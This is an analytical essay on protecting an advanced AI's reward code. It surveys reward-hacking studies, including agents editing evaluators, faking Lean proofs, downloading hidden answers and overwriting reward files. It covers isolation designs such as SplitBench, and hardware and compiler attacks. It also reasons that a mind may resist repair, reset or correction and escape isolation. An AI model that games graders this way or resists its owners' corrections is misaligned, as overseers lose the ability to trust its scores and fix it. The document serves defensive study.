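Atinafu and Cohen ran two types of unprompted agent an equal number of times and report that, with each of the two language models, the agents edited the evaluator in 50% of runs. This would happen if one type edited the evaluator in every run and the other never did. They don't break the rate down by type, so this is only an inference, but otherwise it would be something of a coincidence for two quite different models to have the same rate. If the inference is right, the 50% mostly reflects how one type of agent worked.

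Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, with 7 billion. Both are small by current standards and might well edit the wrong file by mistake. The edits still did damage, since the reported scores tended to exceed the true ones.

Larger models cheated much less often in a different set of tests. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models from leading companies tasks with tempting shortcuts, including chances to tamper with the functions that evaluated them. The models used the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but these lower rates are evidence against expecting half of all agents to attack their evaluators.

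### BenchShield and six kinds of isolation

In *BenchShield* (September 2026), Zheng, Di and colleagues examined agents' runs on three public benchmarks. They selected 456 of more than 31,000 runs for detailed study, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found 419 *exploit episodes*, each a separate route by which an agent tried to raise its score without doing the task properly. The episodes came from 178 task packages, which contain a task's instructions, files and tests.

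Of the 456 runs, 314 (69%) contained an exploit. The runs were not a random sample, and people had deliberately elicited some of the exploits, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

The threat model treats the agent and all the code it runs as hostile, and trusts the host, the operating system and the software that separates one environment from another. Zheng and colleagues sorted the weaknesses that agents used by which of seven properties they violated:

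- *Observation*: the agent cannot see hidden information, such as the expected answers.
- *Authority*: the agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader.
- *Handoff*: only the files that the task asks for pass from the agent to the grader.
- *Provenance*: the recorded score comes from the grader's own output.
- *Failure handling*: a crash, a timeout or a garbled result never counts as a pass.
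- *Release and reset*: logs and leftover files from one run do not help an agent in the next.
- *Adequacy*: passing the test means having done the task.

They then checked which of the recorded routes each of six common isolation measures would have closed on its own. They counted a package as fixed for a given property only if the measure closed every recorded route that violated that property.

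| Measure used alone | Exposed packages fixed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% for observation, authority, handoff and provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the same gain for observation |
| Running the agent without special privileges | About half for observation and for authority |
| Read-only task files | A third for authority |
| Restricting requests to the kernel | About 2% |
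| Blocking the network | About 2% |

Making files read-only had little effect because agents could change what the grader did in other ways. Some altered the software around it, such as a package it loaded. Others wrote through a service that was already running. Read-only reward code would have the same weakness if the mind could replace a library the code uses.

The results for a separate environment are impressive, but Zheng and colleagues calculated them from old runs and did not run the agents again. An agent that found its route blocked might have looked for another, so the figures may overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

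None of the six measures fixed failure handling or adequacy in any package. Isolation controls who can reach the grader, but these two properties depend on how the grader interprets what it receives. In 21 episodes, an agent combined weaknesses by first gaining control of something that belonged to the grader and finally exploiting a flaw that made the grader count a failure as a pass.

Two runs show how an agent can beat a grader that runs in a separate environment. One task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In its own source file, the agent switched on a debugging option that skips the check by Lean's trusted core, then submitted something that wasn't a proof. The grader correctly rebuilt the project from scratch but still gave full marks. Owners who let a mind write proofs about the kernel that confines it would have to ensure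 that the mind's files could not change the proof checker's settings.

In the other task, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's source files on the public internet, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. A different agent did the work honestly and received the same reward, and nothing in the submitted files showed which agent had done the work.

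Agents usually did some legitimate work before they cheated. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. A single check at the start, like measured boot, would have come before most of the attacks.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether they could detect cheating from records kept by the host, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. They used 144 test cases, some honest and some deliberate exploits. Their system gave a verdict in 87.5% of cases, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never certified an exploit as clean. A language model that read only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time, so a mind's own account of its work would probably be poor evidence too.

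### SplitBench and the answers kept outside

Moving the grader to a separate environment doesn't fully protect it, because it often has to run the agent's program there. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, November 2026) describes a solution called SplitBench, a form of privilege separation in which the component that knows the answers never runs the agent's code.

One of their examples is a task to extend a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] gives every second letter, "ace". SplitBench grades it in these steps:

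1. The agent edits the language's interpreter, the program that runs code written in the language. SplitBench then shuts down the agent's environment.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed, but only from directories meant to hold its work. It leaves out any changes to the tests.
3. It adds these files to a clean copy of the original system, which has no network connection.
4. A trusted component called the Oracle sends in the expression "abcdef"[::2]. The expected answer stays with the Oracle.
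5. A small program called the adapter runs the agent's interpreter on the expression and returns the result.
6. SplitBench checks the size and format of the result. The Oracle compares it with "ace" and decides whether the agent has passed.

The agent's code may take over its whole environment, including the adapter, and return any output. Reporting that every test has passed is useless, because the Oracle checks for the output "ace". SplitBench also runs each test, or group of related tests, in a new copy of the environment and then destroys that copy, so one test cannot interfere with another.

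In their threat model, Houlamy and colleagues assume that the attacker may know all the grading code. Only the hidden data, such as expected answers, and a random number chosen for each run must stay secret. They also assume that the containers or virtual machines enforce their boundaries, and they exclude hardware side channels, tests that are too weak and answers that are already public.

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks and succeeded with 180. AI agents did the conversions, at a median cost of about $10 per task. When the researchers graded the same work with both SplitBench and the original graders, the verdicts agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes.

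During the conversions, the AI agents also prepared 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than the 230 successes, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected all its prepared attacks. More than half of the attacks worked on the original benchmarks, which people were using to compare leading models.

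After the conversions were complete, Houlamy and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to pass each task without solving it. In one round, the model had access only to SplitBench's general design. In the other, it could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code for the task, but not the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

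| | General design only | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attacks exploited tests that were too weak from the start, a kind of reward gaming that separation cannot prevent. One task was to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million.

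The faked implementations exploit a limit of the design. One task was to make a library reject certain values that contained line breaks. The attacker left the library unchanged. The adapter had to load the attacker's code to test the library, and that code replaced part of the adapter with a function that looked for line breaks and reported a rejection. The Oracle received the right answers and could not check where they came from.

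One of the two conversion errors was a comment in the Oracle's code that gave away the answer to a chess problem. The other was a failure to grade the server the agent was supposed to set up. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful reader would have noticed both.

No attack got through a flaw in SplitBench itself in 307 completed attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, a run of 307 failures would have a probability of (1 − p)³⁰⁷. This falls to 5% when

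p = 1 − 0.05^(1/307) ≈ 0.01,

so the results are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. That would be low enough for most benchmarks, but not for a mind that could go on trying for years.

Houlamy and colleagues also told the attackers not to escape from their containers, gain higher privileges, send data to the outside, or attack the host and its network controls, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the work. The experiment therefore tested how SplitBench divides up the grading, not how strong the barriers between the parts are. Such barriers can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) covered the incident in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the independent evaluator METR (2026) investigated it. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge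 that a successful attack on the container software would defeat every boundary in their system.

### Applying the results to a mind's reward code

The SplitBench design would suit an evaluator that scores programs written by the mind. The owners could run each program in a disposable environment and pass only its outputs to the reward code. This would be much safer than loading the program into the evaluator's own process, where it could overwrite the reward code. The same setup could protect the update monitor when it tests a correction the mind has proposed.

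The reward code would still have to handle outputs from the agent's program carefully. In one early conversion, the Oracle used a number from that program to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. Houlamy and colleagues then limited the memory of every Oracle. They also count a crash or timeout in the agent's environment as a failed test, which avoids the mistake that none of the isolation measures in Zheng and colleagues' study could fix.

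The stored reward needs separate protection. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe attacks they found while strengthening their own graders. In one, a background process left by the agent's software overwrote the reward file with a 1. They now send the score through a channel the agent cannot write to. In another, an agent tasked with speeding up a cryptographic function wrote code that saved earlier results and returned them when the same inputs came up again. The function appeared to run 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution. The graders now change the inputs on every call.

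Other parts of these results are harder to apply to a mind, because all the graders were outside the model they were grading. The agents could edit files, but not their own parameters. An evaluator that reads a mind's internal concepts has no submitted file to copy into a clean environment. SplitBench also cannot grade everything an agent does. Of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues left out, 14 did not fit the design, including three in which the agent had to deliver a running process. A mind is also a running process, and many of its effects on the world could not be captured in files.

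Another difference is that SplitBench reports its verdicts only to the people running the benchmark, so the agent never learns how it did. A mind does receive its rewards, and each one can leak something about the hidden test. If a test accepts exactly one of eight possible chess moves, a mind that gets its reward after each attempt can find the right move within eight attempts without learning any chess. The owners would have to keep changing the tests, and they might run out of good ones.

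The runs were also short. In the SplitBench study, the median honest attempt took between two and a half and five minutes. Multi-step SWE is closer to a mind's situation, with 5 to 15 steps per task and two to four hours allowed per step. The agent's code carries over from one step to the next, so anything it plants early could affect a later test. Zeng and colleagues deal with this by rebuilding the software from its source files for each grading, running it without special privileges in a separate container, and stopping all its processes before computing the reward. The owners of a mind could do the same with the programs it writes, though not with the mind itself.

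People owned and maintained the machines in all three studies. They configured the containers, kept the hidden answers and decided when to install security updates. A mind that did this work for its owners would control the boundaries these experiments relied on.

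## Which assumptions fail when the mind is the attacker

Security designs usually assume that an attacker gets a limited number of attempts, does not own or maintain the equipment, and knows less about it than its designers do. They also assume that the victim wants to recover afterwards. A mind that attacked its own reward code could violate all of these assumptions. Researchers disagree about whether it would attack at all, and the answer affects how strongly the owners need to protect the code.

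### Whether a mind would attack the lock

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In a March 2008 talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he discussed whether operating system barriers around a system's code could stop it from improving itself. He expected them to fail because, if editing itself served its goals, the system would treat the barriers as "problems to solve" and put all its efforts into getting around them.

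Omohundro thought giving the system an aversion to editing itself would fail too. The system might build other agents to do the forbidden work, or write an interpreter (a program that runs instructions stored as data) and then edit the instructions. A mind that controlled its learning rule could likewise leave the official reward code untouched and learn from a second reward function it had written as data.

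Yampolskiy considered reward functions specifically. Citing earlier work by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he gave three reasons why hiding or hardwiring one is likely to backfire with a superintelligent system:

- Without access to its reward function, the system may be less capable than an unrestricted one.
- It is likely to break the security mechanisms, or to try to get access through a third party.
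- If it realises that its designers have deliberately restricted it, it may try to influence them by any means necessary.

The mind need not lose much capability, because the owners can let it read the reward code and propose changes without giving it write access. The designers are harder to protect, because securing the machine does not protect the people who hold its keys. Adding an outside key holder would not help, since the mind could try to persuade that person too.

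The opposing view is that a sensible mind would leave its reward function alone. Yampolskiy reported that this had become the consensus among researchers who studied the question, and Omohundro shared it. Omohundro's example is a chess machine with a counter that records its wins. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it will increase the counter directly, but if its goal is to win games, it can foresee that a version of itself that did this instead of playing would win nothing, and reject the change. Yudkowsky made the same point about a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die.

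Omohundro expected a system to break barriers that obstruct its goals and to guard the function that defines them. These two claims are compatible because a lock on the reward code obstructs only a mind whose goal is the reward itself, like the machine that cares about its counter. He did allow a few exceptions to the second claim. For example, a system whose reward function takes up a lot of storage might delete the parts it never expects to use. A large reward model could be an attractive target for a mind short of memory.

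Yampolskiy was not convinced, because a mind has to predict the effects of each change and will sometimes be wrong. He concluded that even if a superintelligent machine judged 99% of its self-modifications correctly, it would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second.

That is an exaggeration, because very few of those decisions would be about self-modification, most mistakes would cause ordinary bugs, and a careful mind could test each change on a copy first. But the argument still holds with far fewer than trillions of decisions. If each self-modification independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the probability of at least one error passes 50% after 69 of them.

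The two views call for different kinds of protection. If a mind judges by its present values, ordinary write protection with regular checks may be enough to guard against its own mistakes. Its owners need stronger protection for the update route, because such a mind may resist their corrections, as the agent in the rocks and diamonds puzzle did when it walked around the user. If a mind wants the reward itself, the protection must withstand its best efforts for as long as it runs, and ordinary security assumptions may not hold against such a mind.

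### A million attempts

A lock that fails once in a million attempts sounds very strong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and a million attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 63%. A person who made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to make that many. A thousand copies of a mind, each making one attempt a second, would need about 17 minutes. After 77 minutes, their probability of success would be 99%.

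One defence is to limit the rate of attempts, as a bank does when it blocks a card after a few wrong PINs. The limit has to cover all the copies together. The thousand copies would reach a million attempts in six weeks if each could make one an hour, but if they had to share one attempt an hour, they would make only about 88,000 in ten years, with an 8% chance that at least one succeeds.

A rate limit also requires counting the attempts. An update monitor can count the proposals it receives, but nothing in an ordinary computer counts attempts to disturb memory by reading it. The mind might also build its own copy of the protections on another machine and practise there, where failures would carry no penalty and the owners would not see them.

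Detection can help far more than a rate limit. Suppose the owners notice each failed attempt with probability d, and stop every copy of the mind as soon as they notice one. The mind then has to succeed before the first detection, which happens with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If they notice only one failure in a hundred (d = 0.01), this is about one in 10,000, however many attempts the mind makes. The mind would do better if it could learn which attempts go unnoticed, so d has to hold for the attempts it would choose.

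The owners also have to believe the alarm. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes a family of smartcard processors with a circuit for detecting a suspiciously slow clock. (This is Ross Anderson, not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study.) The clock often fluctuated when a card started up, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit. If a mind had a one in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt, and its owners dismissed 100 alarms and restarted it each time, its overall chance of success would rise to about 1%.

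Patching lowers p over time. Suppose a mind makes 100,000 attempts a month, p starts at 10⁻⁶, and each month's patches halve it. The expected number of successes is

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2,

so the probability that the mind ever succeeds is about 18%. Without the patches, it would almost certainly succeed within ten years. But if the mind doubled its attempts every month, the patches would only keep the monthly risk constant, and the mind would again succeed eventually.

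These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but real attempts seldom are. If a lock always responds to the same request in the same way, repeating a failed request a million times achieves nothing. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the lock has the flaw an attack needs, a thousand copies of the mind that all try this attack still have a one-in-a-million chance between them. Copies of one mind may well think of the same attacks, which would help the defender.

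An attacker can also use earlier attempts to improve later ones. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the protection of the Xbox One, a Microsoft games console, by briefly disturbing its power supply. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the attack had to cause two faults in the same start-up. Each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding settings that achieved even that rate took millions of automated runs.

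A long record of failed attacks is weak evidence of security when the attacker can record its failures and learn from them. After a million consecutive failed runs, a defender might calculate with 95% confidence that the success rate was below three in a million. That bound doesn't hold for future attempts if the attacker has been learning, because its success rate may have risen. If the rate reached one in 10,000, the next 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

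### Devices that their owners attack

Most security products protect the people who own them. On a PC, designers can trust the owner, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report on a talk by Tony Chen of Microsoft. On the Xbox, the owner is a threat, because people who buy a console may use any hardware or software tools at home to break its copy protection. Designers of pay-television cards have the same problem. Consoles and pay-television cards provide the closest thing to a long record of what happens when the attacker owns the device that holds the secret.

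Anderson and Kuhn wrote that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Pay-TV subscribers have that access. In some early systems, the company sent out cards that could decode every channel, then broadcast signals that switched off the channels each subscriber had not paid for. Subscribers found ways to keep the signals from affecting their cards. They could then cancel their subscriptions and continue to watch, because the cancellation had to pass through equipment they controlled.

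A mind that carried messages between its owners and its evaluator could block the owners' corrections. A safer design makes permission expire unless the owners renew it. For example, an evaluator might stop issuing rewards whenever a day passes without a fresh signed message from the owners. If the mind blocked the messages, it would then lose its reward.

Better chips did not solve the problem. Anderson and Kuhn describe the DS5002FP, a processor that a European signals agency had called the most secure on general sale. It encrypted everything it kept in external memory. Kuhn broke it in under three months in a student laboratory, using an ordinary computer and about $300 of other equipment. His method relied on repeated attempts. One search had at most 65,536 possibilities, and the equipment could test more than 300 a second, so the search took less than four minutes.

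After reading a draft of the paper, a senior official at a government agency agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent. A designer can at most make extraction slower and more expensive.

The delay can last years. Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console, back to the first Atari, to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years. But Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that people considered the PlayStation 4 broken by 2016, about three years after its release. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and lasted until March 2026. Gaasedelen's attack works only on the original model, and nobody had yet broken the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X.

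The Xbox One suggests that a small trusted computing base is not enough. Its protection started from about 19 KB of permanent code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*, the code was meant to withstand several deliberate faults from a persistent physical attacker. The attack made the processor execute the code incorrectly, so it did not need a mistake in the code itself. Microsoft cannot patch the affected consoles because the code is part of the chip, according to TechSpot.

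Kotaku reports a suggestion that lack of interest also helped the Xbox One survive. Since 2016, Microsoft has let people pay to install their own programs on it, which is the main reason most people would want to break a console. This is conjecture, but it fits the argument that a mind has less reason to attack the lock if it can get good corrections approved. Approved corrections would not satisfy a mind that wanted the maximum reward, just as Microsoft's offer did not satisfy people who wanted to decrypt games.

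The best reply to this history is that a mind does not have to own its hardware. Anderson and Kuhn say that when an opponent cannot get unsupervised access, "relatively simple measures may suffice". People can keep the evaluator's machine in a guarded room. The physical attacks that broke server enclaves in 2025 would then require a human accomplice, knowing or not. The owners would also have to lock the settings that let software change a processor's voltage and clock speed, or the mind might use them to cause faults without physical access.

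Anderson and Kuhn found that even the designers of nuclear weapons do not rely on clever devices alone. They accept leaving a device unattended if the aim is only to detect tampering some of the time, provided it is massively built and inspected without warning. Seismic sensors that monitor a nuclear test ban are protected this way, in a steel tube under concrete. Anderson and Kuhn recommend explosives and guards if the aim is to be nearly certain that nobody extracts a key. An evaluator that holds a reward-signing key needs this stricter standard.

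They also advise engineers to design systems so that breaking a few devices is not a disaster. So the evaluators for a thousand copies of a mind should not share one secret key. If each evaluator had its own key, a copy that broke into its evaluator would gain control of only its own reward, unless it could teach the others how.

### The mind as maintainer

A guarded room protects hardware only if the guards and technicians can be trusted. Anderson and Kuhn describe a security module that banks use to check customers' PINs. It is essentially a safe with a computer inside, and it erases its keys if anyone opens the lid. A service engineer could disable the alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accept this risk because they keep the modules under observation and closely control service visits. If a mind does the maintenance, its owners have to supervise every repair it makes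 just as closely.

Software maintenance is harder to supervise than a visit to a computer room, because a change can leave no visible trace. Thompson (1984) explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the compiler for the C programming language as his example. The compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" uses a harmless example. Programmers in C write \n for the character that starts a new line. To add \v, for a vertical tab, someone has to tell the compiler once that it means character number 11. After that, the compiler's source code can define \v simply as \v, because the working compiler already contains the number. The 11 is then stored only in the executable program, which passes it on to every later version.

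A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted the code that did both of these things. Once such a compiler was in use, its author could delete that code from the compiler's source, and anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong.

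If a mind maintained the compiler that builds its evaluator, the owners could read and approve every line of the reward code, compile it and still install a different reward function. Measured boot would not detect the substitution if they had taken the approved hash from the same bad executable. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people who use untrusted code. He added that the same attack could hide in a program loader or in a processor's microcode, and would be harder to detect at each lower level.

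For two decades, many people thought that nobody could counter this attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presented a test that uses a second compiler. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its executable and T the second compiler. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself from s, the owners take these steps:

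1. They compile s with T, which produces a compiler X.
2. They compile s again, this time with X, which produces Y.
3. They compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will normally contain different instructions, because T translates source code in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of s, they do the same job and will turn s into the same executable, so Y will be identical to A. If A contains a back door that is not in s, Y will lack it and the two will not match. The test requires the suspect compiler to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

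Wheeler formally proved that diverse double-compiling works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupt. He answers common objections in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. One is that the owners now have to trust the second compiler, T, instead. Wheeler replies that T can be slow, limited or even malicious, as long as it contains no trick that affects this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

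This reply is strong against an outsider, but weaker against a mind that has written or maintained every available compiler. The owners would then need a compiler that the mind had never touched. Wheeler's dissertation lists diversity in time and in environment among the ways to make the test more reliable, so the owners could run a compiler released before the mind existed on an old computer. They would also need a comparison program that the mind had not supplied.

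Passing the test shows only that the executable matches the source code. People still have to read the source, which could openly contain a harmful instruction. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people found one of Microsoft's development tools quietly adding usage-tracking code to the programs it compiled. His method would probably not have detected this.

The method is also difficult to apply to a neural reward model, whose parameters come from training data instead of readable source code. The owners could repeat the training on independent machines and compare the results. But training large networks is expensive, and small differences in the order of arithmetic often produce slightly different parameters. Even identical parameters would show only that nobody had interfered with the training, and the model could still have learned from the data to reward the wrong things.

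Hardware remains the largest gap. Wheeler says that chip designers often cannot legally find out everything on their own chips, because suppliers keep parts of the design secret, and that comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2. A single employee at a chip factory could have planted the sabotage, which may require as little as one extra logic gate. Wheeler has some hope for an X-ray technique that could map a whole chip without destroying it. Until such inspections are routine, owners who let a mind design the evaluator's processor would have little chance of finding sabotage in it.

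### Who understands the system better

Designers usually know their system better than an intruder does, but this advantage can disappear quickly. Anderson and Kuhn describe a Cambridge laboratory technique for working out a chip's design from photographs of each layer. Reconstructing Intel's 80386 processor took two weeks. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) recounts that Gaasedelen could not see what was happening inside the Xbox One, so he built new instruments to observe it.

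A mind would start with more knowledge than either of these attackers. It might have written much of the surrounding software, and it could study copies of itself. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to model themselves very carefully and to look for every weakness in themselves, including ones that no competitor was exploiting yet. Those habits would make such a mind good at both repairing its software and finding a way into its reward code.

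The attacker also needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. Suppose a protection has 20 flaws and the owners find each one with probability 95%, independently of the others. The probability that they find all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the mind has a 64% chance of having at least one left to find. If the protection is simple enough to have only two flaws, that falls to about 10%.

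The owners can reduce the mind's advantage by getting help from other AI systems and testing the protection before the mind encounters it. Anderson and Kuhn report that competing laboratories try to break the security of nuclear weapons before deployment. They contrast this with banks, which disliked any hostile review, and with pay-TV companies, whose hostile review came from pirates after the cards were on sale. An AI system that tests the protection may have reasons to conceal what it finds, so several systems from different developers would be better than one.

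The defender, however, does not have to understand the mind to protect its reward code. A correct proof about a small kernel covers every program that runs on it, including programs that the people who wrote the proof could not understand. In the SplitBench experiment, knowing all the grading code helped the attacking model exploit weak tests, but the model found no flaw in the system's separation of duties.

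Wheeler makes a similar point about his method. It has a formal proof, so an attacker can defeat it only by making one of the proof's assumptions false. A more knowledgeable attacker will therefore concentrate on those assumptions. Kuhn's attack on the DS5002FP, for example, fed the processor chosen inputs and observed what it did, without exploiting a weakness in the encryption algorithm or the chip's physical protection. Apparently neither the designers nor the evaluators had considered this approach.

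Owners can at least write down their assumptions and have people check each one regularly. They may still miss an assumption that nobody has recognised as one, which is why this advantage is the hardest to take away from a mind that understands the machine better than they do.

### When the victim does not want to recover

After an ordinary break-in, the victim helps repair the damage. Anderson and Kuhn recommend that payment systems have a fallback mode, lists of stolen cards and procedures for recovery. These measures work because the bank wants its correct records back, whereas a mind whose reward code has changed may not want the old code back.

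The reason is the same one that keeps a mind from tampering in the first place. Gandhi refuses the pill because he judges its effects by his present values. If someone slipped the pill into his food, he would judge the antidote by his new values and refuse that too. Omohundro's version is an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. It would then work against its original goal, and his argument that systems protect their goals would apply to the new one. (The argument is still mostly informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's case for such tendencies intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical.)

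The rocks and diamonds puzzle illustrates the reversal with numbers. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function initially rates the honest plan, which moves only the diamond, at 90. It rates pushing the diamond and all three rocks into the goal area at −120, because each of 60 steps would earn 1 − 3 = −2. Suppose a hardware fault then changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 1. Each of those steps would now earn 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent rates pushing everything in at 240 and the honest plan still at 90. If its owners offered to repair the fault, the agent would calculate that it would lose 240 − 90 = 150 points by accepting. It therefore has a reason to resist the repair, even though it had no wish to tamper before the fault.

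A rare breach is much more serious when the owners can't undo it. Suppose breaches occur at random, on average once a year. If the owners can undo each one within a day, the reward code is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If the first breach is permanent, then at the same breach rate the probability that the code is still intact is 37% after one year and less than 1% after five.

A wireheading mind that expects to be reset has a reason to resist, even if it already receives the maximum reward. This weakens the argument some people make that wireheading is a fairly safe failure because the mind might do nothing at all and its owners could simply reset it. Yampolskiy lists scenarios in which a machine subdues or kills people to protect its reward channel, or converts more and more matter into memory so that it can store a larger reward. A fixed maximum would remove the reason to store larger numbers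 but not the reason to prevent a reset, and a mind that expected one might behave normally until it could resist.

People can recover from addiction, partly because the drug does not replace everything else they care about and partly because other people intervene. A learning mind might have a similar chance to recover after its reward code is changed, because its learned behaviour does not change until the learning rule processes the false rewards. Before then, the mind might still report the fault, especially if its owners had trained it to do so. The delay could be short for a mind that receives 100 rewards a second, and a mind that plans directly with whatever reward function it finds in memory would have no such delay.

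The safest way to recover after a mind edits its reward code does not need the mind's cooperation. One proposal in Yampolskiy's survey lets an agent edit its reward function but automatically restores the original after a short time. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could repeat the edit after every reset and end up in the same condition.

The owners would need to restore the whole mind from a copy made before the breach and kept on storage the mind cannot reach, as they would after a failed attestation check. They would lose everything the mind had legitimately learned since that copy was made, so early detection would save a lot of work. They would also have to fix the flaw before starting the copy, because the copy would have the same abilities and might find the same way in. If the flaw were in permanent memory, as on the Xbox One, they would have to replace the hardware.

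Even a good backup restores only the machine the owners control. If the altered mind had already started a successor elsewhere, the successor would keep the altered goal and have no reason to accept a repair.
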